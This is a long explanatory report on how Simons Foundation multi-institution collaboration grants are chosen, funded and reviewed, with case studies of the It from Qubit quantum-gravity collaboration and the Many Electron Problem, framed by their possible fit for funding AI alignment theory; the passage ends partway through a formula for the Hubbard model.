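# Simons Collaborations: multi-institution grants for one scientific problem, and their fit to AI alignment theory

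## How a Simons Collaboration is chosen, paid for and reviewed

A Simons Collaboration is a grant that brings together about ten to twenty professors at several universities to work on one stated problem. The money comes from the Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy in New York that supports mathematics and basic science. A grant usually runs for four years, and the foundation can then extend it by up to three more. One professor leads the group as collaboration director. The others who receive a share of the money to run their own research groups are called principal investigators, or PIs. Several divisions of the foundation make these grants. The most important one for theorists is Mathematics and Physical Sciences (MPS), which also funds theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and what resources they need to do it.

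A collaboration director does research inside the project and normally does not work for the funder. A programme manager works for the funder, chooses a goal, picks the teams that will pursue it, and can move or stop their money during the work. Funders that give programme managers wide discretion and short terms follow the ARPA model, named after the US defence research agency now called DARPA. The Simons Foundation also has staff with this title, but their job is different. In 2018, according to the University of Guelph's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences*, a senior program manager at the foundation was the contact for administrative questions about the grant.

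Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and how to tell whether they do. One question is when a system that behaves well in testing will continue to do so afterward. Researchers in this field mostly need time, colleagues and some computing, so a grant for groups of theorists is a plausible way to fund them. Whether their problems are defined precisely enough to qualify depends on the foundation's criteria.

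### Why the foundation began these grants

Jim Simons, who died in 2024, was a mathematician who made his fortune with the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. He and Marilyn Simons set up the Simons Foundation in 1994. When they planned anything large, they gathered experts first, according to the foundation's *Our History*. A 2003 meeting on autism led to the foundation's first major funding programme, the Simons Foundation Autism Research Initiative (SFARI).

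Early in 2012 Simons wanted to repeat SFARI's success in other sciences through more of what he called goal-driven collaborations. He and Marilyn Simons called a weekend meeting at Buttermilk Falls, a small resort on the Hudson River. As the Simons Foundation's *Working as a Team* (2020) recounts, 18 scientists came, and the biologist David Baltimore chaired. They had to decide whether such grants were worthwhile and, if so, what the criteria should be. They agreed unanimously that the idea was good, though this is weak evidence because scientists stood to benefit from the grants. They also suggested topics, two of which soon became collaborations: the origins of life and the "global brain", meaning the coordinated activity across brain regions that underlies memories and decisions.

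Simons supported these collaborations because he thought that large-scale collaboration with a goal "might be a useful way to advance certain areas of science", as the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaborations* quotes him. He doubted that the groups would have all the answers in ten years and expected their subjects only to have moved forward "a fair amount".

The physicist Andrew Millis, then the foundation's associate director for physics, gave a more specific argument for collaborations among theorists. Experimental physicists have to work together by the hundreds because they share expensive machines. Theorists can do most of their daily work alone, so they have no comparable need to meet, but a grant can give them a reason to. Millis accepted that the foundation could instead give the same people the same money as individual grants, without requiring them to talk to one another. He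 called the collaborations "an experiment" in a different way of working.

His comparison raises the question of any such grant's counterfactual effect, meaning what it caused that would not have happened without it. Millis reported in 2017 that people who would not otherwise have worked together had done creative work jointly. That is some evidence that the grants change who works with whom, but it doesn't show whether the science was better than what the same professors would have produced with the same money and no meetings. Millis was also not a neutral witness, since he directed one of the collaborations, on the many-electron problem.

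The programme grew from 10 collaborations across all divisions in 2017 to 18 by early 2020. Jim Simons described the progress of one of them, a group studying the physics of glass, by saying that the researchers were smiling whenever he saw them.

### What an MPS proposal has to show

The foundation's calls for applications have hardly changed in wording over eight years, judging by the copies that university research offices circulate to their staff. A proposal must concern a mathematical or theoretical topic of fundamental importance, and there must also be a significant new development that opens a new area or gives an established field a new direction. On a strict reading, a famous old problem with no new approach would not qualify.

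The foundation does not seem to read the condition very strictly. The Simons Foundation's *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025) gives the case for each of the three MPS awards made that year. The group on black holes and strong gravity, under Nicolas Yunes of the University of Illinois, could point to gravitational-wave detectors, which now supply observations to a subject that was once pure theory. Scott Sheffield's group at MIT and elsewhere wants to base quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics, on probability theory. Its new development is a set of tools mathematicians have built over recent decades, so a development can count as new without dating from the past year. The third group, under Surya Ganguli of Stanford, started from the rapid and largely empirical progress of AI, which has outrun any theory of why it works.

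Applicants must also set out initial activities and goals against which progress can be measured. The word "initial" helps applicants whose problem is still vague in its later stages, because they need a credible start rather than a complete plan. The 2018 and 2020 calls also explicitly allowed questions that are "concrete or conceptual". UC Santa Cruz's *Three open calls* (2022) shows that this allowance still carried a strict condition in 2022, that there be "little doubt that answering them would constitute a major scientific milestone".

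The sentence is missing from the 2025 criteria in UC Santa Cruz's *Two open calls* (2025) and from Carleton University's summary of the 2026 call. These omissions don't establish that the foundation has relaxed its standard, because the university offices may have shortened the text. The foundation's own booklet for the 2025 annual meeting still describes collaborations on questions "both concrete and conceptual", though it describes major milestones as a hope rather than a condition.

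The foundation gives the people as much weight as the topic, and excellent scientific leadership is one of its main criteria. It wants outstanding researchers at a range of career stages, and an organisation that will make them collaborate. At least on paper, a proposal is bad if its researchers plan to keep working separately, however brilliant they are.

The last condition is that the foundation's support should be critical to the project. This criterion comes closest to testing whether the work would happen without the grant, and it looks like the hardest to apply. The applicants are eminent professors, who can usually find money for something close to what they want to do, and they have to argue that they can't. In its call for groups in ecology and evolution, the foundation asks more directly why other agencies and foundations would be unlikely to fund the work.

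### From letter of intent to the year-four review

Applicants first submit a letter of intent in autumn, a short version of the proposal that names a core group of PIs. The foundation uses these letters to choose which groups to invite to submit a full proposal. The latest deadline for letters was October 29, 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences* page. According to Carleton University's page of the same title, the foundation replies in January 2027, and invited groups have until February 25 to submit a full proposal. A director can add further PIs only at that stage.

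After reading the full proposals, the foundation may interview a team about its research plan. The 2018 and 2020 calls include this step, but the shorter summaries of later calls do not. The division's scientific advisory board has seven members, all listed under mathematics or theoretical physics and none under computer science. The division's booklet does not describe the board's role in choosing collaborations.

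The decision and start dates here come from the previous round. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Two Open Calls* (2025), a circular from later the same month, groups that sent letters in October 2025 could expect a decision on July 1, 2026 and funding to start on September 1, ten months after the first letter.

The director has a good deal of power once the grant starts. According to the University of Guelph's copy of the call for 2020 awards, the director sets the scientific agenda, coordinates the other members, monitors progress, decides on research directions and personnel as the work evolves, and serves as the foundation's main point of contact. The director is therefore responsible for noticing and acting when a line of work is failing, but is also a fellow researcher with a stake in the project and probably a long friendship with the people concerned.

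The foundation holds a two-day meeting each year in its New York building, which every member of a collaboration is expected to attend. It pays for that meeting separately. The collaboration's leaders also talk at least monthly, in person or by video.

At the fourth annual meeting, the foundation evaluates the collaboration's "scientific impact" and decides whether to extend it. None of the calls defines impact or sets the level required for an extension. No funding is available after year seven, according to Grantable's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences Grant*, an entry in a commercial database that copies funders' calls and may mix wording from different years.

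### Who can hold the money, and how far it goes

The director must have tenure, or the equivalent, at a US or Canadian educational institution, in a department with a PhD programme. PIs need a tenured or tenure-track post, or the equivalent, at an educational institution anywhere, in any discipline. Companies cannot receive grant funds. Scientists at US national laboratories can join without pay, and the grant can cover their travel. The foundation appears to interpret "equivalent" with some flexibility, since one of the directors it chose in 2026 works at the Perimeter Institute, an independent research institute in Canada. The term probably doesn't cover researchers at AI companies or small non-profits, which produce a good deal of alignment theory.

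A collaboration can receive up to $2 million a year, or $8 million over its first four years. It can spend more in some years than others as long as the total stays within $8 million. The grant includes overheads, the money a university takes for buildings and administration, which the foundation limits to 20%. If an extension were funded at the same rate, all seven years would cost $14 million.

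Divided among the members, the sum looks smaller. The Simons Collaboration on Ultra-Quantum Matter, a group of theoretical physicists under Ashvin Vishwanath of Harvard, started with $8 million for 17 professors at 12 institutions. That comes to

$8,000,000 ÷ (17 × 4) ≈ $118,000

per professor per year. If the universities add the full 20% to direct costs, the amount left for research is

$118,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ $98,000.

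This average, before any shared spending, is roughly the yearly cost of one postdoctoral researcher, with benefits, at an American university. Going by Grantable's list of allowable expenses, the same money may also have to cover the collaboration's own conferences and working meetings, visitors, computers, an administrator, up to a month of summer salary for each investigator, and teaching relief for the director, who may go down to one course a semester. The other members get no teaching relief.

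So for a typical member, the grant means about one extra young researcher and a standing reason to meet the other members. It is too small to support a large group. Anything a collaboration achieves beyond what 17 small separate grants would have achieved has to come from the contact between its members and from the young researchers they share.

### How the rules have changed

| | 2018 call | Call for 2020 awards | 2025 call | 2026 call |
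|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for four years | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| New awards expected | not given | up to two | up to three | not given |
| Letters of intent per person | no limit | no limit | no limit | two, and one full proposal |
| Director's post | tenured, US or Canadian institution | the same, at an educational institution | the same, on a campus in either country, for the whole award | tenured, US or Canadian educational institution, for the whole award |
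| Meetings members must attend | annual, monthly and other lectures | annual | not given | annual |
| Extension | three years | three years | not given | up to three years |

Funding has not changed in eight years, so inflation has reduced its real value. The foundation dropped the requirement to attend monthly meetings from its call for proposals between 2018 and 2020, though collaboration leaders were still meeting monthly at the time.

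The newest change, a limit on how many bids an investigator can join, is the most likely to matter. Until 2025 an investigator could sign any number of letters of intent. From 2026 each may appear on at most two letters and only one full proposal. In a large field, this mainly stops well-known researchers from being listed on every bid. In a field with few tenured researchers, the effect is larger, because the same few people can no longer back several competing plans and will have to agree on one or two.

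The rule has loosened for people who already have a share in a running collaboration. In 2018 and 2020 they could not join a new application. In Grantable's more recent copy, they may apply as long as they do not end up in two funded collaborations.

### How hard the renewal review is

The Simons Foundation lists eight past MPS collaborations, with their dates and members.

| Collaboration | Dates | Years | Director | Other investigators |
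|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and Geometry | 2014–2021 | 7 | Assaf Naor | 19 |
| The Many Electron Problem | 2014–2023 | 9 | Andrew Millis | 17 |
| Homological Mirror Symmetry and Applications | 2015–2022 | 7 | Tony Pantev | unclear |
| It from Qubit: Quantum Fields, Gravity, and Information | 2015–2022 | 7 | Patrick Hayden | 15 |
| Cracking the Glass Problem | 2016–2023 | 7 | Sidney Nagel | 12 |
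| The Non-perturbative Bootstrap | 2016–2023 | 7 | Leonardo Rastelli | 15 |
| Special Holonomy in Geometry, Analysis, and Physics | 2016–2023 | 7 | Robert Bryant | 13 |
| Arithmetic Geometry, Number Theory, and Computation | 2017–2024 | 7 | Brendan Hassett | 5 |

(Under Homological Mirror Symmetry the foundation has repeated the investigators of It from Qubit by mistake, so the real number is missing.)

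All eight collaborations continued past year four. Seven ran for the full seven years, and the Many Electron Problem ran for nine, two more than the rules appear to allow. The foundation's list includes no reason for the extra two years. The Many Electron Problem is an odd case to generalise from because its director also held a post at the foundation for part of that time.

Johns Hopkins University (2025) reports that it joined Learning the Universe, a collaboration that began in 2021, when the project won a three-year renewal. A renewal can evidently add new institutions as well as continue support for existing ones.

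That makes nine renewals out of nine. If the foundation turned down one collaboration in ten, independently each time, the chance of nine renewals in a row would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. At one refusal in five the chance falls to 13%, and at one in three to under 3%. The record is therefore unlikely under a harsh review but compatible with one in which a collaboration is occasionally refused.

These conclusions depend on the list being complete, and it may not be. Funders seldom announce that they have declined to renew a grant, and the foundation keeps the list for its own purposes, so a collaboration that ended quietly after four years could be missing. Even one or two such omissions would change these conclusions.

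The foundation's statements about the grants suggest leniency, though. In 2020 it advertised the programme by pointing to its commitment of up to seven years, longer than most other funders offer. That year Yuri Tschinkel, who directs the MPS division, said the mirror symmetry group might well succeed "in these seven years" in doing what it had first proposed. The group was already past its fourth year, so he may have been counting an extension it had already been granted. Groups seem to face the hard selection at the beginning, when the division picks two or three a year.

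A gentle review could mean that the foundation chooses well and has had no failing projects to stop. It could also mean that four years is too early to tell failure from slow progress in pure theory, or that nobody likes to end a project with so many distinguished members. The dates don't show which explanation is right. The prospect of a review may have made some groups work harder even if the foundation never refused anyone, but that is also hard to see from outside.

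### Longer versions in the life sciences

Outside MPS the grants tend to be longer and sometimes much larger. The Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience, which studies the neural basis of natural behaviour across species, has a ten-year plan. Its six teams share more than $8 million a year, according to Carnegie Mellon University, which is as much as an MPS collaboration can spend over four years. Ten years is long enough for large studies that follow their subjects over time, which ordinary grants rarely allow. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaborations in Ecology and Evolution* gives a term of five years, with one possible renewal, and a suggested budget of $1–4 million a year. For these grants the foundation invites 10 to 20 groups to write full proposals, consults outside reviewers and hears the finalists present before choosing up to three. The autism programme is closest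 to the MPS pattern. Its first call of this kind offered up to $8 million over four years, with a possible three more (SFARI, 2020). The Global Brain collaboration gives each grant to a pair, one theorist and one experimentalist, and had more than 75 investigators by 2020.

### The awards of 2026

In August 2026 the foundation announced two new MPS collaborations. Yair Minsky of Yale directs one on discrete subgroups of Lie groups. A Lie group is a continuous set of symmetries, such as all the rotations of a sphere. A discrete subgroup keeps only some of them, such as the quarter turns that leave a cube inside the sphere looking the same. Three established branches of mathematics study these objects, each in its own way, and Minsky sees "ripe signs of connections" between the three (Simons Foundation, *New Simons Collaboration Will Explore Discrete Subgroups of Lie Groups*, 2026).

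Jaume Gomis of the Perimeter Institute directs the other, on "defects". These are probes of a physical system that extend over a region of space and time, and they can reveal phenomena that measurements at a single point miss. They appear in gravity, the physics of materials and pure mathematics. According to the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Explores Defects in Physics* (2026), the group wants to build on recent successes by some of its investigators. Both collaborations are based on an idea close to the one Millis described in 2017, that specialists who study the same object but lack a common language will make more progress if someone makes them meet.

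The Simons Foundation also announced twelve smaller teams, called Targeted Simons Research Groups, each with three years of funding, on subjects ranging from dark matter to the clouds of distant planets. The money comes from a separate body, Simons Foundation International, and the announcement does not include any amounts. The groups are about half the size of a typical collaboration. Each has between 4 and 10 investigators, including the director, and there are 87 places in all, according to the membership lists in the Simons Foundation's *Targeted Simons Research Groups*. Several members come from the larger collaborations. Gabriel Kotliar, from the Many Electron Problem, is in the group on strange metals, and Lisa Manning and Eric Corwin, both from the glass collaboration, have joined groups on biological form and on random systems.

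The twelve descriptions are a fair guide to the goals the division will accept. The foundation has funded both specific and broad ones. Nima Arkani-Hamed's group, at the Institute for Advanced Study and elsewhere, wants to solve one model of particle interactions exactly, at any interaction strength, and an outsider could tell whether it had succeeded. Glennys Farrar's group on cosmic magnetism has a list of six initial projects. Aditi Mitra's group is looking for the "organizing principles" of quantum matter that never settles into equilibrium, and only an expert could judge its progress.

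None of the twelve has theoretical computer science as its main subject. A computer scientist with a risky idea but no group of twenty would more likely apply to the division's older programme, Targeted Grants in MPS. These grants run for up to five years, and the Simons Foundation accepts letters of intent at any time, including for theoretical work in computer science.

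## It from Qubit: bringing two fields together on quantum gravity

It from Qubit was a Simons Collaboration that began in 2015, held its last conference in 2023, and tried to understand gravity with ideas from quantum computing. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, describes planets and galaxies very well but fails at the scale of subatomic particles, where quantum mechanics applies. For about a century, physicists have looked for a theory of quantum gravity that would cover both. The collaboration's members hoped to get closer to one through quantum information theory, the study of how quantum systems store and process information.

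The Simons Foundation announced this grant and one other in *New Simons Collaborations* (2015). Patrick Hayden, a quantum information theorist at Stanford, directed it. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Physics Professor Vijay Balasubramanian*, the members came from six countries, and the foundation chose the project from "hundreds of proposals", a figure that probably includes letters of intent. The name adapts "it from bit", the physicist John Wheeler's slogan for the idea that physical things originate in information. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit.

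### The four questions and the timing

John Preskill (2023), in *It from Qubit*, a speech at the last conference, recalled how he and four colleagues had presented the plan to the foundation on April 30, 2015. They had built the proposal around questions such as these:

- Does spacetime emerge from entanglement? Entanglement is a link between quantum systems that gives the whole a definite state even though the parts have none of their own. Space and time might arise from such links between more basic things, as temperature arises from moving molecules.
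- Do black holes have interiors?
- How do quantum fields store information and spread it through space?
- Can quantum computers simulate all physical phenomena?

It is hard to say what would count as a full answer to any of these enormous questions, but the members had reasons to expect progress soon. In 1997 Juan Maldacena, later one of the collaboration's investigators, had found that a theory of gravity inside a certain model universe is equivalent to a theory without gravity on that universe's boundary. Physicists call this equivalence AdS/CFT. The model universe, anti-de Sitter space, works like a closed container in which light sent outward comes back. In 2006 Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi connected entanglement on the boundary with the areas of surfaces inside, which suggested that entanglement was related to the shape of space.

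According to Preskill, the "firewall" idea brought the two fields together, although he and most of his colleagues think it is wrong. In 2012 Ahmed Almheiri, Donald Marolf, Joseph Polchinski and James Sully argued that an old black hole should have a firewall, a layer of extremely high energy, at its edge. They reasoned that radiation leaving the black hole late in its life has to be strongly entangled with matter just inside for the edge to be smooth, and with the radiation that left earlier for information to be preserved. Quantum mechanics does not allow both. To find the mistake, physicists who worked on gravity had to learn a good deal of quantum information theory.

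In 2014 Almheiri, Xi Dong and Daniel Harlow discovered that AdS/CFT has the mathematical structure of an error-correcting code, of the kind that protects data in a quantum computer. Preskill remarked that few researchers at the time knew both subjects well enough to see the connection. This was a good argument for the grant, because if such discoveries need people who know both fields, teaching each group the other's subject should lead to more of them.

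### A shared language as a goal

The collaboration made communication between the two fields one of its purposes. The Simons Foundation's *It From Qubit* describes them as separate communities with "significant barriers" between them, and lists education as an aim alongside the scientific ones.

The first major event was a two-week school and workshop at the Perimeter Institute in Canada in July 2016. "We all taught each other", Hayden recalled in the Simons Foundation's *It from Qubit and the Gravity of a Quantum Universe*, because the members did not know each other's technical language. Lectures began at an introductory level, and graduate students solved problems alongside well-known researchers. According to Scientific American's *Tangled Up in Spacetime*, the organisers had expected about 90 people but admitted roughly twice as many and ran five satellite sessions for the rest. Participants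 in Munich were to work through the exercises together in the morning and watch the Canadian lectures in the afternoon, according to the ASC newsletter (2016).

The collaboration then met about every three months, in countries as far apart as Japan and Argentina, and sponsored more schools. It encouraged its postdoctoral fellows to spend time at other institutions, which spread methods between groups. Researchers without a share of the grant could attend many of the events and present their work, but the annual meeting in New York was limited to invited guests, at least in 2021, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on It from Qubit Annual Meeting*. The annual meetings left some room for dissent. In 2019 Jonathan Oppenheim, one of the investigators, presented a theory in which gravity is not quantum, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on It from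 Qubit Annual Meeting 2019*.

Training young people in both fields was an important part of the plan. Ted Jacobson, a gravity theorist at the University of Maryland, estimated in Perimeter Institute's *In search of a common language* that about eight of the ten people with the most interesting new ideas were young. Vijay Balasubramanian, one of the investigators, added that if spacetime turned out not to be built from entanglement, the students would still do "wonderful things in other directions". They probably would, but any grant that trained clever students would have the same benefit.

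By 2023, according to Preskill, most serious researchers in quantum gravity knew the core concepts of quantum information. He made no similar claim about information theorists' knowledge of gravity, and the learning seems to have gone mostly in one direction. Still, the group largely achieved a shared vocabulary, which was an easier goal for eight years than explaining space and time. It is less clear how much of this the grant caused, since Hayden and Preskill had already published a paper meant to interest both communities in 2007.

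### How information gets out of a black hole

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly give off radiation, shrink and vanish. The radiation in his calculation was random and did not depend on what had fallen in. If someone threw a diary into the black hole, nobody could recover its contents, even in principle. Quantum mechanics rules this out, because a complete description of a system at one time fixes its state at every other time. Physicists call this conflict the black hole information problem.

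Physicists track the problem using the entropy of the radiation, which here measures how strongly the radiation is entangled with the black hole. In Hawking's calculation, this entropy keeps rising. But a shrinking black hole eventually has too few possible states to be entangled with so much radiation, and once it has evaporated, the radiation has nothing left to be entangled with. The physicist Don Page therefore argued that the entropy must rise until a point now called the "Page time" and then fall back to zero. AdS/CFT implied that Page was right, at least in the model universe, because the theory on the boundary never loses information, but it did not show what was wrong with Hawking's calculation.

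Error-correcting codes helped to find the answer. The simplest code stores a 0 as 000 and a 1 as 111, so that a majority vote can repair one wrong digit. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a quantum code spreads the information over many entangled qubits and recovers it when some are lost. In AdS/CFT, similarly, part of the boundary is enough to reconstruct part of the interior. To find out which part, physicists use the generalised entropy of a surface X:

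S_gen(X) = A(X) / 4G_N + S_bulk(X)

A(X) is the area of the surface, and G_N is Newton's constant, which sets the strength of gravity. S_bulk(X) is the ordinary entropy of the matter and radiation on one side of the surface. The formula uses units in which the speed of light, Planck's constant and Boltzmann's constant all equal one. The rule is to find every surface at which a small shift leaves S_gen unchanged, then take the one with the lowest S_gen. That value is the entropy of the boundary system. The boundary system encodes the part of the interior between this surface and the boundary.

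Penington (2019), in *Entanglement wedge reconstruction and the information paradox*, applied this rule to a black hole that forms from collapsing matter and then evaporates. In anti-de Sitter space the radiation would bounce back, so Penington let it drain into a separate reservoir. Two surfaces then compete. One is empty, with no area, and its generalised entropy is just the entropy S_rad that Hawking would have assigned to the radiation. The other lies slightly inside the edge of the black hole, or horizon, and its generalised entropy is almost exactly the horizon's area divided by 4G_N. The true entropy is the smaller of the two:

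S = min(S_rad, A_hor / 4G_N)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon term starts at 100. When it has dropped to 75 and S_rad has reached 30, the entropy is 30. Later the horizon term is 45 and S_rad is 70, so the entropy is 45 and falling. The entropy switches from S_rad to the horizon term when the two are equal, at the Page time.

After the switch, the distant reservoir encodes most of the interior, which the boundary system describing the black hole encoded before. Physicists call the region encoded this way an "island". This encoding undermines the firewall argument, because the matter inside and the early radiation are not independent systems, and entanglement with one can also be entanglement with the other. A small diary thrown into the black hole after the Page time can also be recovered after a short delay, as Hayden and Preskill predicted in 2007 from a simple model.

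Almheiri, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion in *The entropy of bulk quantum fields and the entanglement wedge*, for a theory of gravity with only one dimension of space. The theory is simple enough that they could calculate the surface's position explicitly, and they found the same jump and delay. The two papers appeared on the same day in May 2019.

Both papers took the entropy rule as given. Later work derived it by calculating with several copies of the black hole joined by wormholes. Nobody has worked out how to read the information in practice, as Penington told the Simons Foundation.

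Almheiri and colleagues were also cautious about what their result meant. The surface might mark the end of any meaningful space, with nothing inside it, or the interior might exist and the reservoir might somehow encode it. They pointed out that an ordinary calculation of the reservoir's entropy still gives Hawking's answer, so something in the usual description must fail, but they did not know exactly what.

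### Who did the work

Hayden thought this was perhaps the collaboration's biggest result. Its authors had quite different connections to the grant.

| Author | Institution in 2019 | Connection to It from Qubit | Funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoff Penington | Stanford | Hayden's doctoral student; the foundation later called him a collaborator | US Air Force research office, US Energy Department |
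| Donald Marolf | UC Santa Barbara | Led one of the listed projects | US National Science Foundation, University of California |
| Henry Maxfield | UC Santa Barbara | Took part in three of the listed projects | A postdoctoral fellowship, University of California |
| Netta Engelhardt | Princeton | Outsider who attended meetings | Princeton, US National Science Foundation |
| Ahmed Almheiri | Institute for Advanced Study | Outsider, a "close friend" of the collaboration | Government of the United Arab Emirates |

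Neither paper acknowledges a Simons grant, which means that other funders paid for most of the authors' time. The grant may still have contributed, because papers often don't acknowledge money for meetings and visits.

Penington gave the collaboration a lot of credit, telling the foundation that its members "had developed all these tools" and he only had to apply them in the right context. But some of the tools predate the grant. Engelhardt and Aron Wall proposed the rule for finding the surface in 2014, and the discovery about error-correcting codes dates from the same year. In his paper, Penington also described a 2018 article by Almheiri as an important breakthrough and thanked Edward Witten for first suggesting that arguments of this type might explain the paradox. Neither man was on the collaboration's project lists. Other support was also available. ORAU's *Cosmos and Quibits Abstracts*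 shows that by 2018 Raphael Bousso of Berkeley was leading a separate project on quantum gravity and quantum information, with Hayden among its investigators.

Two teams finished at the same time, which suggests the result was close regardless of who funded it. But It from Qubit may be why it was close, because the collaboration may have spread the necessary knowledge among both members and outsiders. Almheiri, who had no share in the grant, thought most leaders of the field had some connection to it. The grant's most likely effect was to bring the result forward, perhaps by a year or two, and to give it a large audience that could build on it at once.

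The collaboration's project list describes seven projects in some detail, each with a leader and named participants, and none of them was to calculate the entropy of an evaporating black hole. A reviewer who only compared the work with that list would have missed the best-known result. The foundation noticed it, and its report on the December 2019 annual meeting, seven months after the two papers, described "a flood of insights".

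### Whether islands need a massive graviton

The most persistent scientific objection is one that *Massive Islands* (Geng and Karch, 2020) pointed out: letting a model universe leak energy into a reservoir gives its gravitons a mass. Gravitons are the particles that would carry gravity, as photons carry light, and in general relativity they have no mass. Every reliable calculation of the Page curve in more than three spacetime dimensions involved massive gravitons. When Geng and Karch reduced the mass to zero in their own model, the islands stopped contributing. If islands exist only where gravitons are massive, they may be irrelevant to real black holes.

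Antonini, Chen and colleagues replied within weeks in *An apologia for islands* (2025). *Critical Islands* (2020) had already explained that a single quantity in that model sets both the graviton's mass and the strength of gravity, so gravity vanishes as the mass goes to zero. The reply added that the black hole also takes infinitely long to evaporate in this limit, so it never reaches the Page time, before which no island should be expected. This seems a good answer to the argument from the zero-mass limit.

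Geng, Karch and others had by then made a stronger argument, which *An Algebraic Resolution of the Firewall Paradox* (2026) summarises. Anyone can measure the total energy in a region from far away, through its gravitational pull. So if something changes inside an island, the change should be detectable in the rest of the model universe. Yet the island is supposed to belong to the reservoir alone. Geng (2025), in *Making the Case for Massive Islands*, explains that giving gravitons a mass removes the contradiction because their pull then fades exponentially with distance, so changes inside the island can go undetected in the rest of the model universe. Geng also extends the case to the type of one-dimensional model that Almheiri's group used, which has no moving gravitons.

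Antonini and colleagues, including Penington and Maxfield, answer that an operation inside the island can avoid detection even with massless gravitons. The operation must be defined relative to a nearby feature, such as a lump of matter, instead of the distant boundary, so that a compensating change close by hides it from outside. This works to any order of approximation, provided the surrounding spacetime has no exact symmetry. They concede that it is unlikely to work in an exact theory, but their account of islands needs only the approximate version. They also give examples of islands with massless gravitons and no reservoir, including one for radiation that escapes into ordinary flat space.

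Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an island. Antonini's group includes any separate piece of the interior that the radiation encodes. Their critics exclude cases where the radiation itself is in a region with gravity, which rules out some of the new examples. After long discussions, the two sides agreed on most of the technical points but not on how to interpret them, and Geng still holds that the mass is necessary.

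The argument continued in three 2026 papers. *Massless Islands in Wedge Holography* found that in one family of models a massless graviton does not by itself prevent islands. *Massive Gravity @ 15* still presents the critics' argument as a structural problem, and *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* defends the link between islands and graviton mass. The dispute does not affect the conclusion that information escapes in anti-de Sitter space, which AdS/CFT already guaranteed. It is still uncertain how far the 2019 explanation applies to our universe.

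### The charge of overselling

Sceptics raised a broader version of this question in 2016. They doubted that the programme could achieve much with such an unrealistic model, since our universe is expanding and has no walls. Engelhardt told Scientific American that this was "one very valid criticism" and that she wanted to be sure that understanding the toy model would carry over to "the real deal". Brian Swingle, a member of the collaboration, defended the model as a useful step towards the real problem. Eva Silverstein of Stanford, who was not a member, supported the work but warned the field against focusing too narrowly on one approach.

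Penington gave a more technical defence in 2019. He saw no obvious reason why the entropy rule should apply only in anti-de Sitter space, and he sketched how it might work in flat space, where radiation escapes without a reservoir. His argument was a reason to continue the research, but it did not prove that the rule applies outside anti-de Sitter space.

The critics have a better case against the publicity than against the research. The foundation's 2022 article concluded from the black hole calculations that "Hawking was wrong, and quantum mechanics is safe". The papers support this for a model universe, given an assumed rule. In the same article, Hayden said that almost everyone in the field now agreed that quantum information was the right way to think about many of these problems. He may well be right, but he directed the project, so his estimate of its influence should be discounted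 somewhat.

### What was still unanswered in 2023

In his closing speech, Preskill was proud of the collaboration and frank about what it had not done. He said there was still no complete answer to what is inside a black hole. The 2019 calculations show where the information about the interior is stored after the Page time, but they do not settle what someone who fell in would find.

He was also dissatisfied with what physicists knew about the origin of spacetime. They had an exact description of the boundary but none of the interior, except that it was equivalent to the boundary. Until they can define the boundary and the interior separately, he argued, the claim that the two are equivalent "will remain unsatisfying". He asked what the atoms of space are, a question he borrowed from Polchinski, a founding member who had died by then.

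He gave no verdict on the other two questions, but he listed advances that bear on them, such as new mathematics for describing entanglement in quantum fields and experiments that use controllable quantum systems to imitate others. Eight years of work had not fully answered any of the four questions, but it had made the one about black holes much sharper and produced new methods for the other three. Preskill recalled Maldacena telling the foundation in 2015 that the black hole information problem was their fruit fly, a simple case to practise on before they tried to cure cancer, by which he meant understanding the Big Bang. Preskill said they had not yet achieved that larger goal.

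Much of the work has continued without the grant. Hayden, Penington and Swingle were in Bousso's project by its March 2023 meeting, according to the GeoFlow Collaboration's *The Geometry and Flow of Quantum Information*. Research has also moved toward closed universes, which have no boundary and are therefore hard to handle with methods that store everything on one. Penington encountered this difficulty in 2019, when he considered the closed-off region of space that an evaporated black hole leaves behind. He reasoned that such a region has only one possible state, a conclusion he called "perhaps somewhat controversial".

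## The Many Electron Problem: rival methods tested on shared benchmarks

The Many Electron Problem was a Simons Collaboration, directed by Andrew Millis of Columbia University, that ran from 2014 to 2023 and developed better ways to calculate how large numbers of electrons behave together. Electrons determine whether a material is hard or soft and whether it conducts electricity, and physicists had known the equations for them for more than 80 years. Unlike the members of It from Qubit, who were looking for a theory, Millis's group had one but couldn't calculate reliable numbers from it.

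Several research communities had invented approximate methods for the many-electron problem, each with its own errors. The collaboration worked mainly through shared benchmarks, in which groups with different methods calculated the same quantity for the same system and compared their answers.

### Why many electrons are hard to compute

Suppose electrons move on a grid of sites. Each site can be empty, hold one electron with spin up, hold one with spin down, or hold one of each. (Spin is an electron's built-in magnetism, which points one way or the other.) So N sites have 4^N possible arrangements, and a quantum state assigns a number to each. That means about four billion numbers for 16 sites and about 10^154 for a grid of 16 by 16 sites, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

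Direct calculation can handle only two or three dozen electrons, according to the Simons Foundation's *Center For Computational Quantum Physics* (2017). Antoine Georges, a physicist at the Collège de France and one of the collaboration's leaders, expected better computers to add perhaps one electron every few years.

The usual way to deal with such numbers is Monte Carlo, which samples some of the possibilities at random. This is also hard for electrons, because swapping two of them reverses the sign of the quantum state, so the samples come with plus and minus signs and almost cancel. The number of samples needed for a reliable answer then grows exponentially too, which physicists call the sign problem. Every practical method makes some approximation to avoid these two obstacles, and a group that uses only one method often can't tell how large its error is.

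### The Hubbard model

Most of the collaboration's tests used the Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons in a solid:

H = −t Σ_⟨i,j⟩,σ (c†_iσ c_jσ + c†_jσ c_iσ) + U Σ_i n_i↑ n_i↓

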